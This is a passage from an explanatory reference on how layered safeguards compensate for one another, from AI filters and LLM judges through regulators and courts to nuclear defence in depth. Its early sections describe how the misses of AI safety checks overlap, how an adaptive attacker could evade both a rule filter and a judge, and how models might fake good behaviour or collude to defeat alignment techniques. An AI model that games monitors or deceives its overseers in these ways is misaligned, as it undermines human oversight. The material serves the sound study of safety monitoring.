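The rule filter is part of AgentTrust, software that Yang described in earlier reports, and it had an advantage on two of the three sets of examples. Before Yang took these measurements, the project had used one set to tune the filter, and the developers had filled gaps in the rules that another set exposed. The filter missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those sets, but 53% in the third, which covered areas the rules weren't written for. A check that misses half the cases lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. The third set was also too small to show clearly that the rule filter overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another.

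Yang then tried the filter and three judges on 558 risky pieces of code collected by another team. Each check missed between 60% and 77% of them. The rule filter's misses still overlapped less with the judges' than the judges' did with each other, but the filter-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The clean result on the main data may therefore be close to the best case.

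Yang also did not show that the filter and the judges were independent. They missed so few of the same actions that the data allow a wide range of answers. For one pair, the odds that the judge missed an action could have been anywhere from about half as high to more than twice as high when the rule filter missed it too. Yang had chosen a standard for declaring independence before collecting most of the judges' verdicts, and the results didn't meet it.

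The way referrals were scored had a large effect on the results. OpenAI's judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those referrals count as catches, which makes it by far the best judge, but 9.8% if they count as misses, which makes it an ordinary one. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the scoring. Counting referrals as catches is right only if a company has someone who reads them and usually decides correctly.

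The overlap between judges is the study's most robust finding. It reappeared when Yang repeated the work with different versions of the Anthropic models, even though one judge's miss rate changed from 17% to 4%. The cause of the overlap is less clear. Some actions may be hard for every language model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but Yang's estimates of how much of the excess overlap this explains range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

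Nobody in this experiment tried to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and may be able to mislead the judge with the same text. Yang warns operators not to treat a score near two as protection against someone who looks for the cases that both checks miss.

### Errors that language models share

According to Yang's review, other researchers have reached similar results about language models. In *Correlated errors in large language models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than not. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* that the more errors models share, the worse they are at supervising one another. This is awkward for developers because having one model check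 another is among the cheapest layers they can add. Kohli (2026) studied panels of AI judges using a different measure of overlap, in a paper titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

Safeguards can also share errors when they use different methods but depend on the same model. Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They included text filters, a safety classifier and probes that read the model's internal activity. Unlike Yang, Alotaibi and colleagues used an attacker who adapted to the defences. Misses overlapped in all fifteen pairs they could measure, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. This is similar to the range for Yang's judges, which was 0.33 to 0.60 under the stricter scoring.

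All seven defences protected the same model and used it in some way, whereas Yang's rule filter used no model. This may explain why only the rule filter's failures were nearly independent, but the attacker may also explain it. When Alotaibi and colleagues compared attacks of similar difficulty, almost all of the overlap in failures disappeared. They couldn't establish whether the defences shared any specific weakness beyond being less effective against the same attacks.

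### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

These experiments all concern existing checks, whereas Dung and Mai's comparison is about far more capable future AI, which nobody can yet test.

Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies train models now. They are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. In iterated amplification, a human divides tasks into smaller ones, and the model's skills are built up from those. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act.

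| Condition that might defeat a technique | Techniques affected (of seven) |
|---|---|
| The model behaves dangerously in situations unlike its training | 6 |
| The model learns early on to fake good behaviour | 4 or 5 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 or 5 |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes the model misbehave widely | 4 |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
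| AI systems collude with each other | 3 to 5 |
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | 2 or 3 |

Some of the ranges reflect Dung and Mai's own doubts. Others exist because their text and summary table disagree, notably about whether faked good behaviour and collusion could defeat iterated amplification.

The three techniques that fit current practice share five of the seven failure conditions, so using all three adds less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since the only condition that threatens both is dangerous behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Scientist AI avoids even that condition, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it.

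Each entry in the table is two researchers' judgement, not a measurement, of whether a condition gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing. The table doesn't distinguish a remote possibility from a near certainty, and two techniques threatened by the same condition need not both fail when it occurs. We therefore can't use the table to calculate φ or the chance that all seven techniques fail together. It is most useful as a list of conditions under which developers should test several techniques at once.

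### Filters and regulators

None of these studies measures correlation between layers of different kinds, such as a company's filters and its regulator. Yang's rule filter and judges work very differently, but both belong to the technical layer, and one company would normally run both.

Independence would be hard to measure for layers such as regulators. Yang could show every check the same 560 actions and count the misses, but a regulator doesn't judge single actions. A researcher would need a large collection of incidents and near misses that recorded which layers could have noticed each problem and which did. Such a collection would tend to lack the incidents that every layer missed, which matter most for the calculation.

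Yang's near-independent pair is weak evidence about whether a filter and a regulator fail independently. A filter and a regulator look for problems in such different ways that they may well miss different ones. But a regulator often depends on what the company reports, and if the company's own monitoring misses an incident, the company may have nothing to report.

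## Why can one layer stand in for another better than the reverse?

One layer can make up for another's failures better than the reverse when their individual miss rates differ, even though they share the same joint miss rate. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful cases, a regulator working alone would miss 90%, and 9% get past both. The filter then catches nine in ten of the cases the regulator would miss, while the regulator catches only one in ten of the cases the filter misses.

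Overlap in what the two layers miss hurts the weaker backup more. If 9.8% of cases get past both layers instead of 9%, the filter still catches 89% of the regulator's misses, but the regulator catches only 2% of the filter's.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a regulator would miss so many cases, or what happens when losing one layer makes another less effective.

### What a backup needs

A backup layer has to cover the AI system involved. The people or software in that layer have to receive information about the problem, they need the power to stop it, and they have to act in time. The share of harmful cases that the backup stops is therefore

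coverage × information × power × speed

Each factor is the share of cases that pass one step, counted among those that passed the steps before it.

In an invented example, a regulator has to make up for failed filters. The rules cover all the systems, and the regulator learns of 40% of the failures, has the legal power to act on 90% of those, and acts in time on half of the failures it has the power to act on. That stops 1 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 18% of the harm. Unlimited legal powers would raise the figure only to 20%, because the regulator would still miss 60% of the failures and act too late on half of the rest.

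Some layers cover a good deal more than others. A filter protects only the products its developer puts it on, so someone refused by one chatbot can try another company's. A regulator's rules can apply to every developer in the country, and a cloud provider's terms apply to all its customers. Journalists can investigate any company, but only a few at a time.

Layers differ in the kind of information they have, as well as the amount. A chatbot's filter processes every message but has no access to what the user does elsewhere. A company that sells DNA knows what a customer orders but not what he asked a chatbot. Some risks arise only when several companies' products interact, and no single developer can observe these, according to an essay on AI risk management published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A regulator who collects reports from many companies might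 notice risks that each company's own monitoring would miss even if it worked perfectly.

A filter can only block a message. A regulator can fine a company or order a product off the market, a court can make the company pay its victims, and a cloud provider can close an account. Campaigners have to persuade someone else to do one of these things.

### The race between response and harm

Speed is the easiest of the four properties to calculate. Let H be the average time from the failure of a safeguard until the harm happens, and R the average time until another layer responds. If both times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that the event is equally likely to come at any moment as long as it hasn't come yet, the chance that the response comes first is

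H / (H + R)

The formula follows from the rates of the two events, 1/R for the response and 1/H for the harm. The probability that the response comes first is its share of the combined rate, (1/R) / (1/R + 1/H), which simplifies to the formula above.

| Average response time | Harm takes an hour on average | Harm takes 30 days | Harm takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 99.97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
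| One hour | 50% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| One day | 4% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 50% | 92% |
| One year | 0.01% | 8% | 50% |

Filters work on the timescale in the top row of the table. A regulator's inquiry more likely falls in one of the bottom two rows, and a new law may take longer still. So a regulator can hardly ever stop an AI agent while it is deleting a database, but has a fair chance of stopping a harm that builds up over months, such as a chatbot worsening its users' mental health.

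The exponential assumption makes slow responses look more effective against fast harms than they are. The 4% in the table comes from cases in which a response that usually takes a day arrives within the hour, or the harm takes unusually long. If the response always took exactly one day, it would beat a one-hour harm only about four times in 100 billion. Against the 30-day harm, the chance would stay at 97%.

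Responses also have stages, all of which have to finish before the harm happens. If a regulator needs ten days on average to notice a failure and another 20 to decide what to do, its chance of finishing both before a harm that takes 30 days on average is 30/40 × 30/50, or 45%. Cutting the first stage to one day, for example by making companies report failures promptly, raises this to 58% without any change in how the regulator decides.

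A regulator may act too late to stop the first harmful requests and still prevent most of the harm. Suppose a gap in a filter lets through one harmful request a day and would stay open for a year. If the company closes it after 30 days on the regulator's orders, 30 requests will have succeeded, but the other 335 won't. Regulators can therefore compensate for filters that fail repeatedly in the same way. They are of little use if the first failure is a catastrophe, unless they acted before the product was released.

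When a filter stands in for an absent regulator, speed is rarely the problem. The filter responds in time to nearly everything it recognises, but its coverage and power are limited.

### When losing one layer blinds another

The calculations so far don't include the regulator's dependence on what companies report. According to the Knight Institute essay, the EU's AI Act mostly leaves providers to evaluate their own models and systems, even high-risk ones. The exception is AI that is, or is a safety component of, a type of product that needs outside evaluation.

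In the earlier example, the regulator learned of 40% of failures. Suppose 35 of those percentage points came from company reports and five from other sources. If the company's monitoring fails along with its filters, the regulator learns of only 5% of failures, and the share of harm it stops falls from 18% to just over 2%, even though its budget, staff and legal powers are unchanged.

This can happen without anyone at the company lying. The Knight Institute essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that the routines that make a firm efficient can also filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. It also quotes the regulatory scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who consider firms' lack of independence an especially serious weakness in monitoring. Other scholars it cites accept regulators' dependence on companies as unavoidable, because companies have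 far more expertise and money than governments do. If they are right, the regulator can't easily do without the company's tests, so a failure of those tests does more damage.

Campaigners and journalists depend on disclosure even more, since they usually have no right to demand documents. Employees can leak some of the missing information, at some risk to themselves. Outside critics are more effective when regulators publish inspection reports, because without those reports they have little to work with.

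A filter depends least on the other layers. Once a developer has installed it, it can block a message without anyone's approval, and it would keep running on the day a government closed its AI regulator. But it can't punish a careless company, compensate a victim or change what is profitable for the company. Over several years, even the filter may depend on the regulator, because managers who no longer fear a fine may decide that the filter costs too much.

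### The twelve pairs

With four layers, there are twelve ways for one to stand in for another. The ratings below are this reference's own analysis, based on the four properties rather than on measurements. They assume that each layer has roughly the powers it has in most countries today.

| If this layer fails | Technical layer | Institutional layer | Civil society | Infrastructure layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
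| **Technical** | – | **Strong against slow harm, weak against fast harm.** Regulators can suspend a product or order repairs, if they find out in time. | **Weak.** Researchers can find and publish the fault, but can't switch anything off. | **Partial.** Operators can close accounts or refuse orders quickly, but only where the harm passes through their service. |
| **Institutional** | **Partial.** Filters still block misuse their developers foresaw, but do nothing about a developer who won't install them. | – | **Weak to partial.** Publicity can shame a company into changing, but a company can also ignore it. | **Partial.** Operators can set terms for their customers, but may not want to lose a large one. |
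| **Civil society** | **Weak.** Monitoring records what happened, but the developer decides who may read the records. | **Partial.** Inspectors can demand documents, but lose outside tips and public pressure. | – | **Weak.** Operators know about abuse of their own services, but have little reason to criticise customers in public. |
| **Infrastructure** | **Partial.** A model can refuse to help with a dangerous order, but not if the customer never uses that model. | **Partial.** Lawmakers can make screening compulsory, but officials can't check each order themselves. | **Weak.** Testers can reveal which suppliers don't screen, but can't block a shipment. |  – |

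Whether the technical or the institutional layer compensates better depends on the kind of harm. The filter is by far the better backup against a harm that takes an hour, but the regulator is the better one when a company cuts corners for years.

The difference between institutions and civil society is more consistent. An inspector with legal powers can do part of a journalist's work, such as obtaining an internal memo, but a journalist can't give orders as an inspector can. Even so, civil society is hard to replace. Developers, regulators and infrastructure operators all have reasons to keep quiet about their own mistakes, and outsiders who had no part in them are more likely to publicise them.

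### Forbidding deployment

The strongest substitution in the table is an institution that forbids a company to deploy a system. If the company obeys, the system has no users to protect, so it doesn't matter whether the filters work. No technical safeguard can substitute for the institution in the same way, because a safeguard has no effect if the company leaves it out.

A ban before release also avoids the race between response and harm. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who argues that AI systems may be hard to control once they exist, but that this doesn't make their development any harder to regulate beforehand. A ban after release may come too late, because if a company has published a model for anyone to download, the regulator can't recall the copies. A ban on release alone still lets the company use the model internally.

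Banning a system gives up everything useful it would have done. A product might bring its users benefits worth $50 million a month but, without working safeguards, have a 1% chance each month of causing $2 billion of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a month, so a ban would cost society a net $30 million a month. If the chance were 5%, the expected loss would be $100 million a month and a ban would save a net $50 million. For a new kind of AI system, a regulator probably can't tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, and so can't tell whether a ban would do more good than harm.

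Regulators can reduce the losses from a ban by forbidding less. They might suspend one feature, such as an agent's access to the internet, or let a company release a product only to customers it has checked. But a partial ban relies on the company's technical controls to keep the feature off or unchecked customers out, so it brings back some of the dependence that a full ban avoids.

### Courts and regulators

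Economists studying the choice between liability and regulation have examined in detail how each can make up for the other's failures. Both belong to the institutional layer, but a regulator sets safety rules before anyone is harmed, while under liability a court makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. The court has to wait for a victim to sue, though the victim often knows things about the harm that no official does.

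In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. He argued that everyday accidents should mostly be left to the courts. If a man cuts down a tree and it hits his neighbour's garage, he knew more about the tree than any regulator could, he can probably pay, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Serious hazards to health and the environment often don't meet these conditions, which is a reason to regulate them.

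The same reasoning has a mathematical version, which Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out. A company spends x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. The best amount of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h

Under liability, a company counts only the part of the harm it expects to pay for. If its assets are y and the chance that victims sue is q, it minimises

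x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. A company with $60,000 that might cause $100,000 of harm, and has a 50% chance of facing a suit, therefore takes only as much care as if the harm were $30,000.

Regulators have a different weakness in the model. They don't know how much harm each company could do, so they have to set one standard for all. The best single standard suits the average company, so the more dangerous companies take too little care and the safer ones too much.

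In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. If regulation is the only protection, the best standard makes every company spend $86.12 on care. If liability also applies, the best standard depends on how strong the threat of a lawsuit is.

| Company's assets and chance of a suit | Better if used alone | Best standard if used together | Companies that the standard affects |
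|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with possible harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with possible harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the bottom row, regulation can fully make up for the loss of lawsuits, but not the reverse. If courts stopped hearing such cases, nothing would change, because the regulatory standard already makes every company take more care than fear of a lawsuit would. If the government abolished the standard, companies would take less care and society would be worse off. In the top two rows, each layer adds something to the other, and a regulator can set a lower standard because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it.

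Shavell then assumed that the regulator knows something companies don't. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a suit, the best joint standard is $70 if the risk is what companies believe. It rises to $81 if the regulator knows that an accident would do $10,000 more harm than companies believe, and falls to zero if it would do $10,000 less.

### Uncertainty about what courts will demand

Shavell's argument for combining liability and regulation depends on companies that can't pay for the harm they cause or might never be sued. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) showed that regulation can be useful even without these problems. It examined negligence, the usual liability rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. The company has to guess that standard before an accident happens.

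To see why the guess matters, suppose a company already takes the socially best amount of care and is considering spending one dollar less, which would add a dollar to the expected harm. The company thinks the court's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range centred on its present spending, so it expects a 50% chance of having to pay if there is an accident. It would save a dollar and expect to pay 50 cents of the extra harm.

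But spending less also makes a finding of negligence slightly more likely, and then the company has to pay for the whole accident. If the range is $1 million wide, each dollar cut raises that chance by one in a million. With expected accident costs of $100,000, this adds 10 cents to the company's expected liability. The company is still 40 cents better off, so it cuts its spending. If the range is only $100,000 wide, the added liability is a full dollar, so the company loses by cutting and would rather spend more than is best for society.

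In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give three conditions under which a company is likely to take too little care and a safety standard can correct this: it is very uncertain what courts will require (their example is genetic engineering), extra care is expensive, or the company expects courts to ask for too little. A minimum standard then rules out the lowest levels of care. The company also learns from it that a court won't accept less, and so takes more care than the standard requires. For this reason, a regulator should set the standard below the level of care that is best for society.

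If none of the three conditions holds, fear of lawsuits may already make companies too careful, and a safety standard makes this worse. So safety standards and the threat of lawsuits complement each other only in some circumstances. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the proof needed an additional, mild assumption and supplied it.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

Many AI companies could not pay for the worst harm they might do. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem for AI legal services, which often come from young companies with little money. Some of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service. Large AI developers can pay for much more, but they could hardly cover the damage from a pandemic. Money also can't fully compensate for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds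 that this is one of the situations where using both liability and safety regulation may be best.

AI companies may also escape lawsuits. Users may not learn that an AI system harmed them, and the harm may stay hidden for years, as *Generative AI as Digital Media* notes. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, gives the standard remedy, which is to raise damages to make up for the cases that escape. If only one harmful case in ten leads to payment, the court should award ten times the harm. But this remedy fails when a company lacks the money, since one that can't pay $1 million can't pay $10 million either.

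Insurance doesn't fill the gap either. An insurer can strengthen liability by demanding safer behaviour before it sells a policy, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurers can regulate only as far as liability extends. If AI developers aren't liable for some kind of harm, they have little reason to buy insurance against it.

Of the factors in Shavell's scheme, knowledge fits AI least well. Developers know most about their own models, which favours liability, but no developer knows much about risks that arise between several companies' products, and regulators may not either. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated rules made in advance can't reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system, and calls for more attention to what happens afterwards. This is a good argument against relying on advance rules alone,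 but it doesn't show that liability would be enough. The paper also reports that existing liability law fits AI harms badly.

Uncertainty about the legal standard seems the most likely of Kolstad and colleagues' conditions to hold, because courts have decided few cases about how careful an AI developer must be. It is harder to say whether this uncertainty leads developers to take too little care. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* cites research finding that liability often deters companies too much and discourages useful new products, which could be true for a small AI legal service. But when the harm far exceeds what a company can pay, Shavell's reasoning strongly suggests that liability deters too little. In that case, regulation makes up for weak liability better than liability makes up for weak regulation.

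### Asymmetries can change

One could object that these differences reflect how governments happen to fund and equip each layer, not what the layers are able to do. A regulator that takes an average of 30 days to act has a 3% chance of stopping a harm that takes a day. If the same regulator had a live feed of incident reports, engineers on duty at night and the power to suspend a product by telephone, its average response time might fall to two hours, which would raise the chance to 92%. With its own laboratory and direct access to models, it would also depend less on the company's tests.

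The objection holds for much of the table. In nuclear power, IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* gives the government the task of providing operators, regulators and the public with the authority and openness they need to reinforce each other. A law that protects whistleblowers or gives researchers access to data can likewise raise civil society's rating from "weak" to "partial" in several cells. Neglect can also lower ratings, so a regulator that was a good backup five years ago may be a poor one after budget cuts.

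But some differences between the layers would remain no matter how much funding each one had. A filter cannot compensate a victim, and a regulator cannot read every message before a chatbot answers it. If lawmakers gave campaigners the power to order a product off the market, the campaigners would become another regulator, and someone outside would still have to monitor them.

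## What do nuclear accidents show about losing a layer?

The ratings of the twelve pairs rest on reasoning, but investigators of nuclear accidents have traced what the remaining safeguards did after others failed. In the three best-known accidents, the amount of radioactive material that escaped depended largely on whether any safeguard was unaffected by whatever had disabled the others. The industry also has a strict rule for the far more common case in which a plant loses one safeguard and no accident follows.

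### Five levels and one rule

The IAEA's 1996 report on defence in depth gives each of its five levels an aim and the means of achieving it.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to normal | Control systems, inspections |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency cooling and other safety systems |
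| 4 | Control worse accidents and keep radioactive material inside | Extra measures by the staff, protection of the containment building |
| 5 | Protect people if radioactive material gets out | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

The levels follow the course of an accident, so they don't match the four layers around AI one to one. The plant's operator is responsible for most of the first four levels, and public authorities carry out most of the fifth.

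The report states that having several levels "does not justify continued operation in the absence of one element". The spare levels are there for failures that nobody expects, and an operator who uses one of them to cover a known defect has less protection left against those failures. Stopping the plant may still look wasteful, since with four good levels it would probably run safely for a week without the fifth.

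By the same reasoning, the report says that plans for managing a severe accident must not be used to excuse design faults at earlier levels, and that confidence in those levels is no reason to drop evacuation plans. Independent levels aren't feasible for a few events, such as the sudden bursting of the reactor vessel, so engineers have to take several precautions against the event itself, including better materials, regular inspections and wider safety margins.

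### How long a plant may run with a safeguard missing

Operators can't follow the rule literally, because equipment breaks and needs maintenance. American licences deal with this through technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work at a plant and what the operator must do when some of it fails. The NRC's *Operability Guidance* calls the lowest acceptable performance a "limiting condition for operation". Under the federal regulation in the eCFR, an operator who doesn't meet that condition must shut down the reactor or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit.

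The remedial action usually has a deadline. Under the technical specifications of one American plant, an operator who loses a diesel generator has seven days to repair it. A total limit of 14 days stops a series of different faults from extending the deadline indefinitely. If both generators are out, an American licensing document allows the plant to run for no more than two hours. An NRC document allows one hour to fix a fault in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. After that, the operator has six hours to bring the reactor to standby and 36 to cool it down completely.

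A calculation with invented figures shows why the deadlines differ so much. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once in 20 years, and each of its two generators fails to start one time in 20. With one generator out for seven days, the chance of losing all power in that time is

1/20 × 1/20 × 7/365

or about 1 in 21,000. With both generators out, the chance is about 1 in 88,000 over two hours, but it would be about 1 in 1,000 over seven days. The shorter deadline keeps the more serious fault from adding more risk than the lesser one.

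The seven-day figure is valid only if the second generator is as reliable as before. If bad fuel stopped the first one, the second may be running on the same fuel. If that raises its chance of failure to one in two, the chance of losing all power within seven days rises tenfold, to about 1 in 2,100. The specifications therefore give the operator 24 hours to either show that the working generator doesn't have the same fault or test it. This applies the idea behind the beta factor, because the operator has to treat one generator's failure as evidence about the other.

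A rule that the NRC circulated in 1980 covers pumps that have lost their emergency power supply. Such a pump still runs on normal power, so an operator might count it as working. The rule permits this only if normal power is available and every other pump that could do the same job is in order. Otherwise, an operator could count two impaired pumps as backups for each other.

According to the licensing document, an immediate shutdown carries its own risk when both generators are out. An accidental trip of the plant's own generator could also cut off the outside power. The IAEA report cites risk studies in which core damage was about as likely during shutdown as during operation, partly because operators often take safety systems out of service during shutdown. A regulator who orders an immediate stop may therefore replace one risk with another, and a short deadline is a compromise between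 the two.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An indicator in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators believed the reactor held too much water and reduced the flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactive material got out.

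The IAEA report names Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as cases in which wrong actions by the staff triggered common-cause failures. At Three Mile Island, one misunderstanding defeated Levels 2 and 3 together, because it led the operators both to leave the leak open and to turn down the pumps that were making up for it. The containment compensated for the loss of both levels because its walls did not depend on the operators understanding what was happening.

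In April 1986, staff at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a test with the emergency cooling system switched off and the reactor in an unstable state. The power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor. It had no containment comparable to the one in Pennsylvania, so only Level 5 was left. The authorities evacuated the nearest town the next day, but evacuation could not contain the radioactive material, which the wind spread over much of Europe.

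Weak regulation contributed to the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA report concludes from it that nuclear power needs an effective regulator and a safety culture, meaning an organisation in which people put safety first. A stronger Soviet regulator could have insisted on a safer reactor or stopped the test, but only before the accident began. The report notes that most severe accidents leave a good deal of time between the first fault and the point at which nobody can save the core. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than an hour and misused it. At Chernobyl, the harm came faster than anyone could respond, so only safeguards already in place could have helped.

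The containment building at Three Mile Island may not account for the whole difference between that accident and Chernobyl. The explosions at Chernobyl were much more violent than anything that happened at Three Mile Island, and the building might not have withstood them.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut every power line to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, the emergency generators started, and the safety systems worked as designed. For about an hour, the generators fully made up for the loss of grid power.

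The tsunami then flooded generators, batteries and electrical panels and wrecked the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) concluded that the flood challenged the first three levels at the same time and caused equipment to fail at each of them. The designers had allowed ample margins for earthquakes but not for extreme floods.

That left Level 4, for which the staff had some useful equipment. After an earthquake at another of its plants in 2007, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had installed connections that let fire engines pump water into the reactors. But fire engines pump at low pressure, the pressure inside the reactors was high, and the valves that could have released it needed electricity. At Unit 3, the crew managed to lower the pressure and get water in on 13 March, and the fire engines cooled the fuel from then on.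 According to the IAEA's technical volume on the accident, the core had already suffered serious damage by that time. The reactor's own cooling systems had kept running until early that morning, so pumping in water worked but began some hours too late to prevent a meltdown.

The flood also cut power to the instruments, which led the staff to misdirect some of their effort. Hydrogen from Unit 3 leaked through shared pipes into the building of Unit 4 and exploded there on 15 March. The operators couldn't read the water level in Unit 4's storage pool for used fuel and concluded that the fuel was overheating. They moved people and equipment to the pool, although the water never fell to the level of the fuel. The IAEA considers their concern justified, given what they knew.

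At Fukushima Daiichi, three cores melted. The containments around them eventually leaked, but they still held back part of the radioactive material under temperatures and pressures far beyond their design limits. Level 5 provided much of the remaining protection, as the authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres and restricted food and drinking water. In Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an IAEA official says that the public received very low doses of radiation and that no health effects could be attributed to them. Evacuation removed much of the danger to health, but it did not make up for the lost land, and four years later many people were still living away from their homes.

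### The reactors that survived

Daiichi's other two reactors, Units 5 and 6, had five emergency generators. Four used seawater for cooling and stopped because the tsunami had disabled the seawater pumps, though the generators themselves weren't flooded. The fifth, which was air-cooled and stood above ground in a separate building, kept running. The staff laid a temporary cable from it to Unit 5 and brought both reactors to a safe, cold state by 20 March.

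Four generators with the same weakness gave no more protection than one would have, but a single generator with a different cooling method saved two reactors. The staff also had an easier task than at Units 1 to 3, because neither reactor had been running when the earthquake struck, so the fuel gave off less heat.

The tsunami also reached three other nuclear plants on the same coast. The heights in the table come from Okamoto (2021), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, and the counts of power lines come from an industry paper that Nuclear Engineering International summarised.

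| Plant | Height of tsunami | Outside power lines lost | Power that remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 14 m | 7 of 7 | One generator, at Unit 6 | Three meltdowns |
| Fukushima Daini | 7 m | 2 of 4 | Outside power and some generators | Safe shutdown |
| Onagawa | 13 m | 4 of 5 | Outside power and some generators | Safe shutdown |
| Tokai Daini | 6 m | 3 of 3 | Two of three generators | Safe shutdown |

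The industry paper concluded that the three other plants avoided a meltdown because each kept some source of power. Onagawa, the most instructive comparison with Daiichi, met a wave almost as high, but its ground was still about a metre above the water, even after the earthquake lowered the site by a metre. Because of this prevention at Level 1, its staff did not need to do most of what the staff at Daiichi had to attempt at Level 4.

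Of the three, Fukushima Daini came closest to disaster. All four of its reactors had been running, and three of them could no longer pass their heat to the sea. But the control rooms still had electricity, so the staff could read their instruments, lower the pressure and pump in water by other routes. Okamoto estimates that this gained them about three days.

They used the time to rebuild the cooling system. Masuda, who was in charge of the site, writes in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response* (2014) that a military plane and lorries brought new motors, and about 200 people laid nine kilometres of cable within a day. This would normally take 20 people more than a month. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* puts the time at 30 hours and the weight of the cable at about five kilograms a metre, or some 45 tonnes. Masuda had rejected a proposal to take power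 from the cooling system at Unit 3, the only one still working, because he didn't want to overload it. By the morning of 15 March, all four reactors were cold.

The same company ran Daini and Daiichi, so better corporate management can't explain this contrast. Skill at the site mattered, but so did a lower wave and surviving power lines. The earthquake also struck on a Friday afternoon, when Masuda had about 500 people to call on, although maintenance contractors couldn't get to the plant. On a Sunday night, the same plan might have failed for lack of workers.

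### When institutions share an assumption

Some people at TEPCO had reason to expect a tsunami of this size. Before the accident, the company made trial calculations using an earthquake model that a Japanese government body had proposed in 2002, and the estimated flood levels were similar to those of March 2011. TEPCO was still studying the matter when the tsunami came and had taken no further precautions.

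The regulator could have demanded them. But Japanese rules didn't require operators to reassess natural hazards over a plant's lifetime, and they required little preparation for severe accidents. The IAEA's 2015 report traces much of this to a basic assumption in Japan that the plants were safe. As Gil recounts, operators accepted that assumption, and neither the regulator nor the government challenged it. The public and its representatives didn't challenge it hard enough either.

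This is a common-cause failure among institutions. Suppose an operator, a regulator and a group of outside scientists each have a one in five chance of overlooking a hazard. If they judge it independently, all three will overlook it one time in 125. If the operator and the regulator both rely on the scientists, all three will overlook it one time in five. Japanese scientists didn't consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, and both the operator and the regulator relied on that kind of estimate.

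In 2007, an IAEA team reviewing Japan's regulatory system noticed part of the problem. It wrote that the country had no legal rules for accidents worse than those the plants were designed for, because preventive measures were thought to make the plants safe enough. Of the four things a backup needs, the reviewers had the information and enough time, four years before the accident, but they lacked power because they could only recommend changes. Gil notes that the regulator had not carried out some of the IAEA's recommendations by the time of the accident.

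According to the IAEA's 2017 report on national safety systems, an independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, found that the root causes were cultural and institutional. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called the disaster man-made. On this account, a higher sea wall would have prevented this accident, but the habits that had kept anyone from building it would have remained.

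### Two attempts at repair

The 2017 report applies defence in depth to institutions. It describes three sub-systems: the nuclear industry, the regulator, and stakeholders such as workers, the public, journalists and parliament. Each should be independent of the other two but open to them, and no single failure or shared weakness should be able to disable all three.

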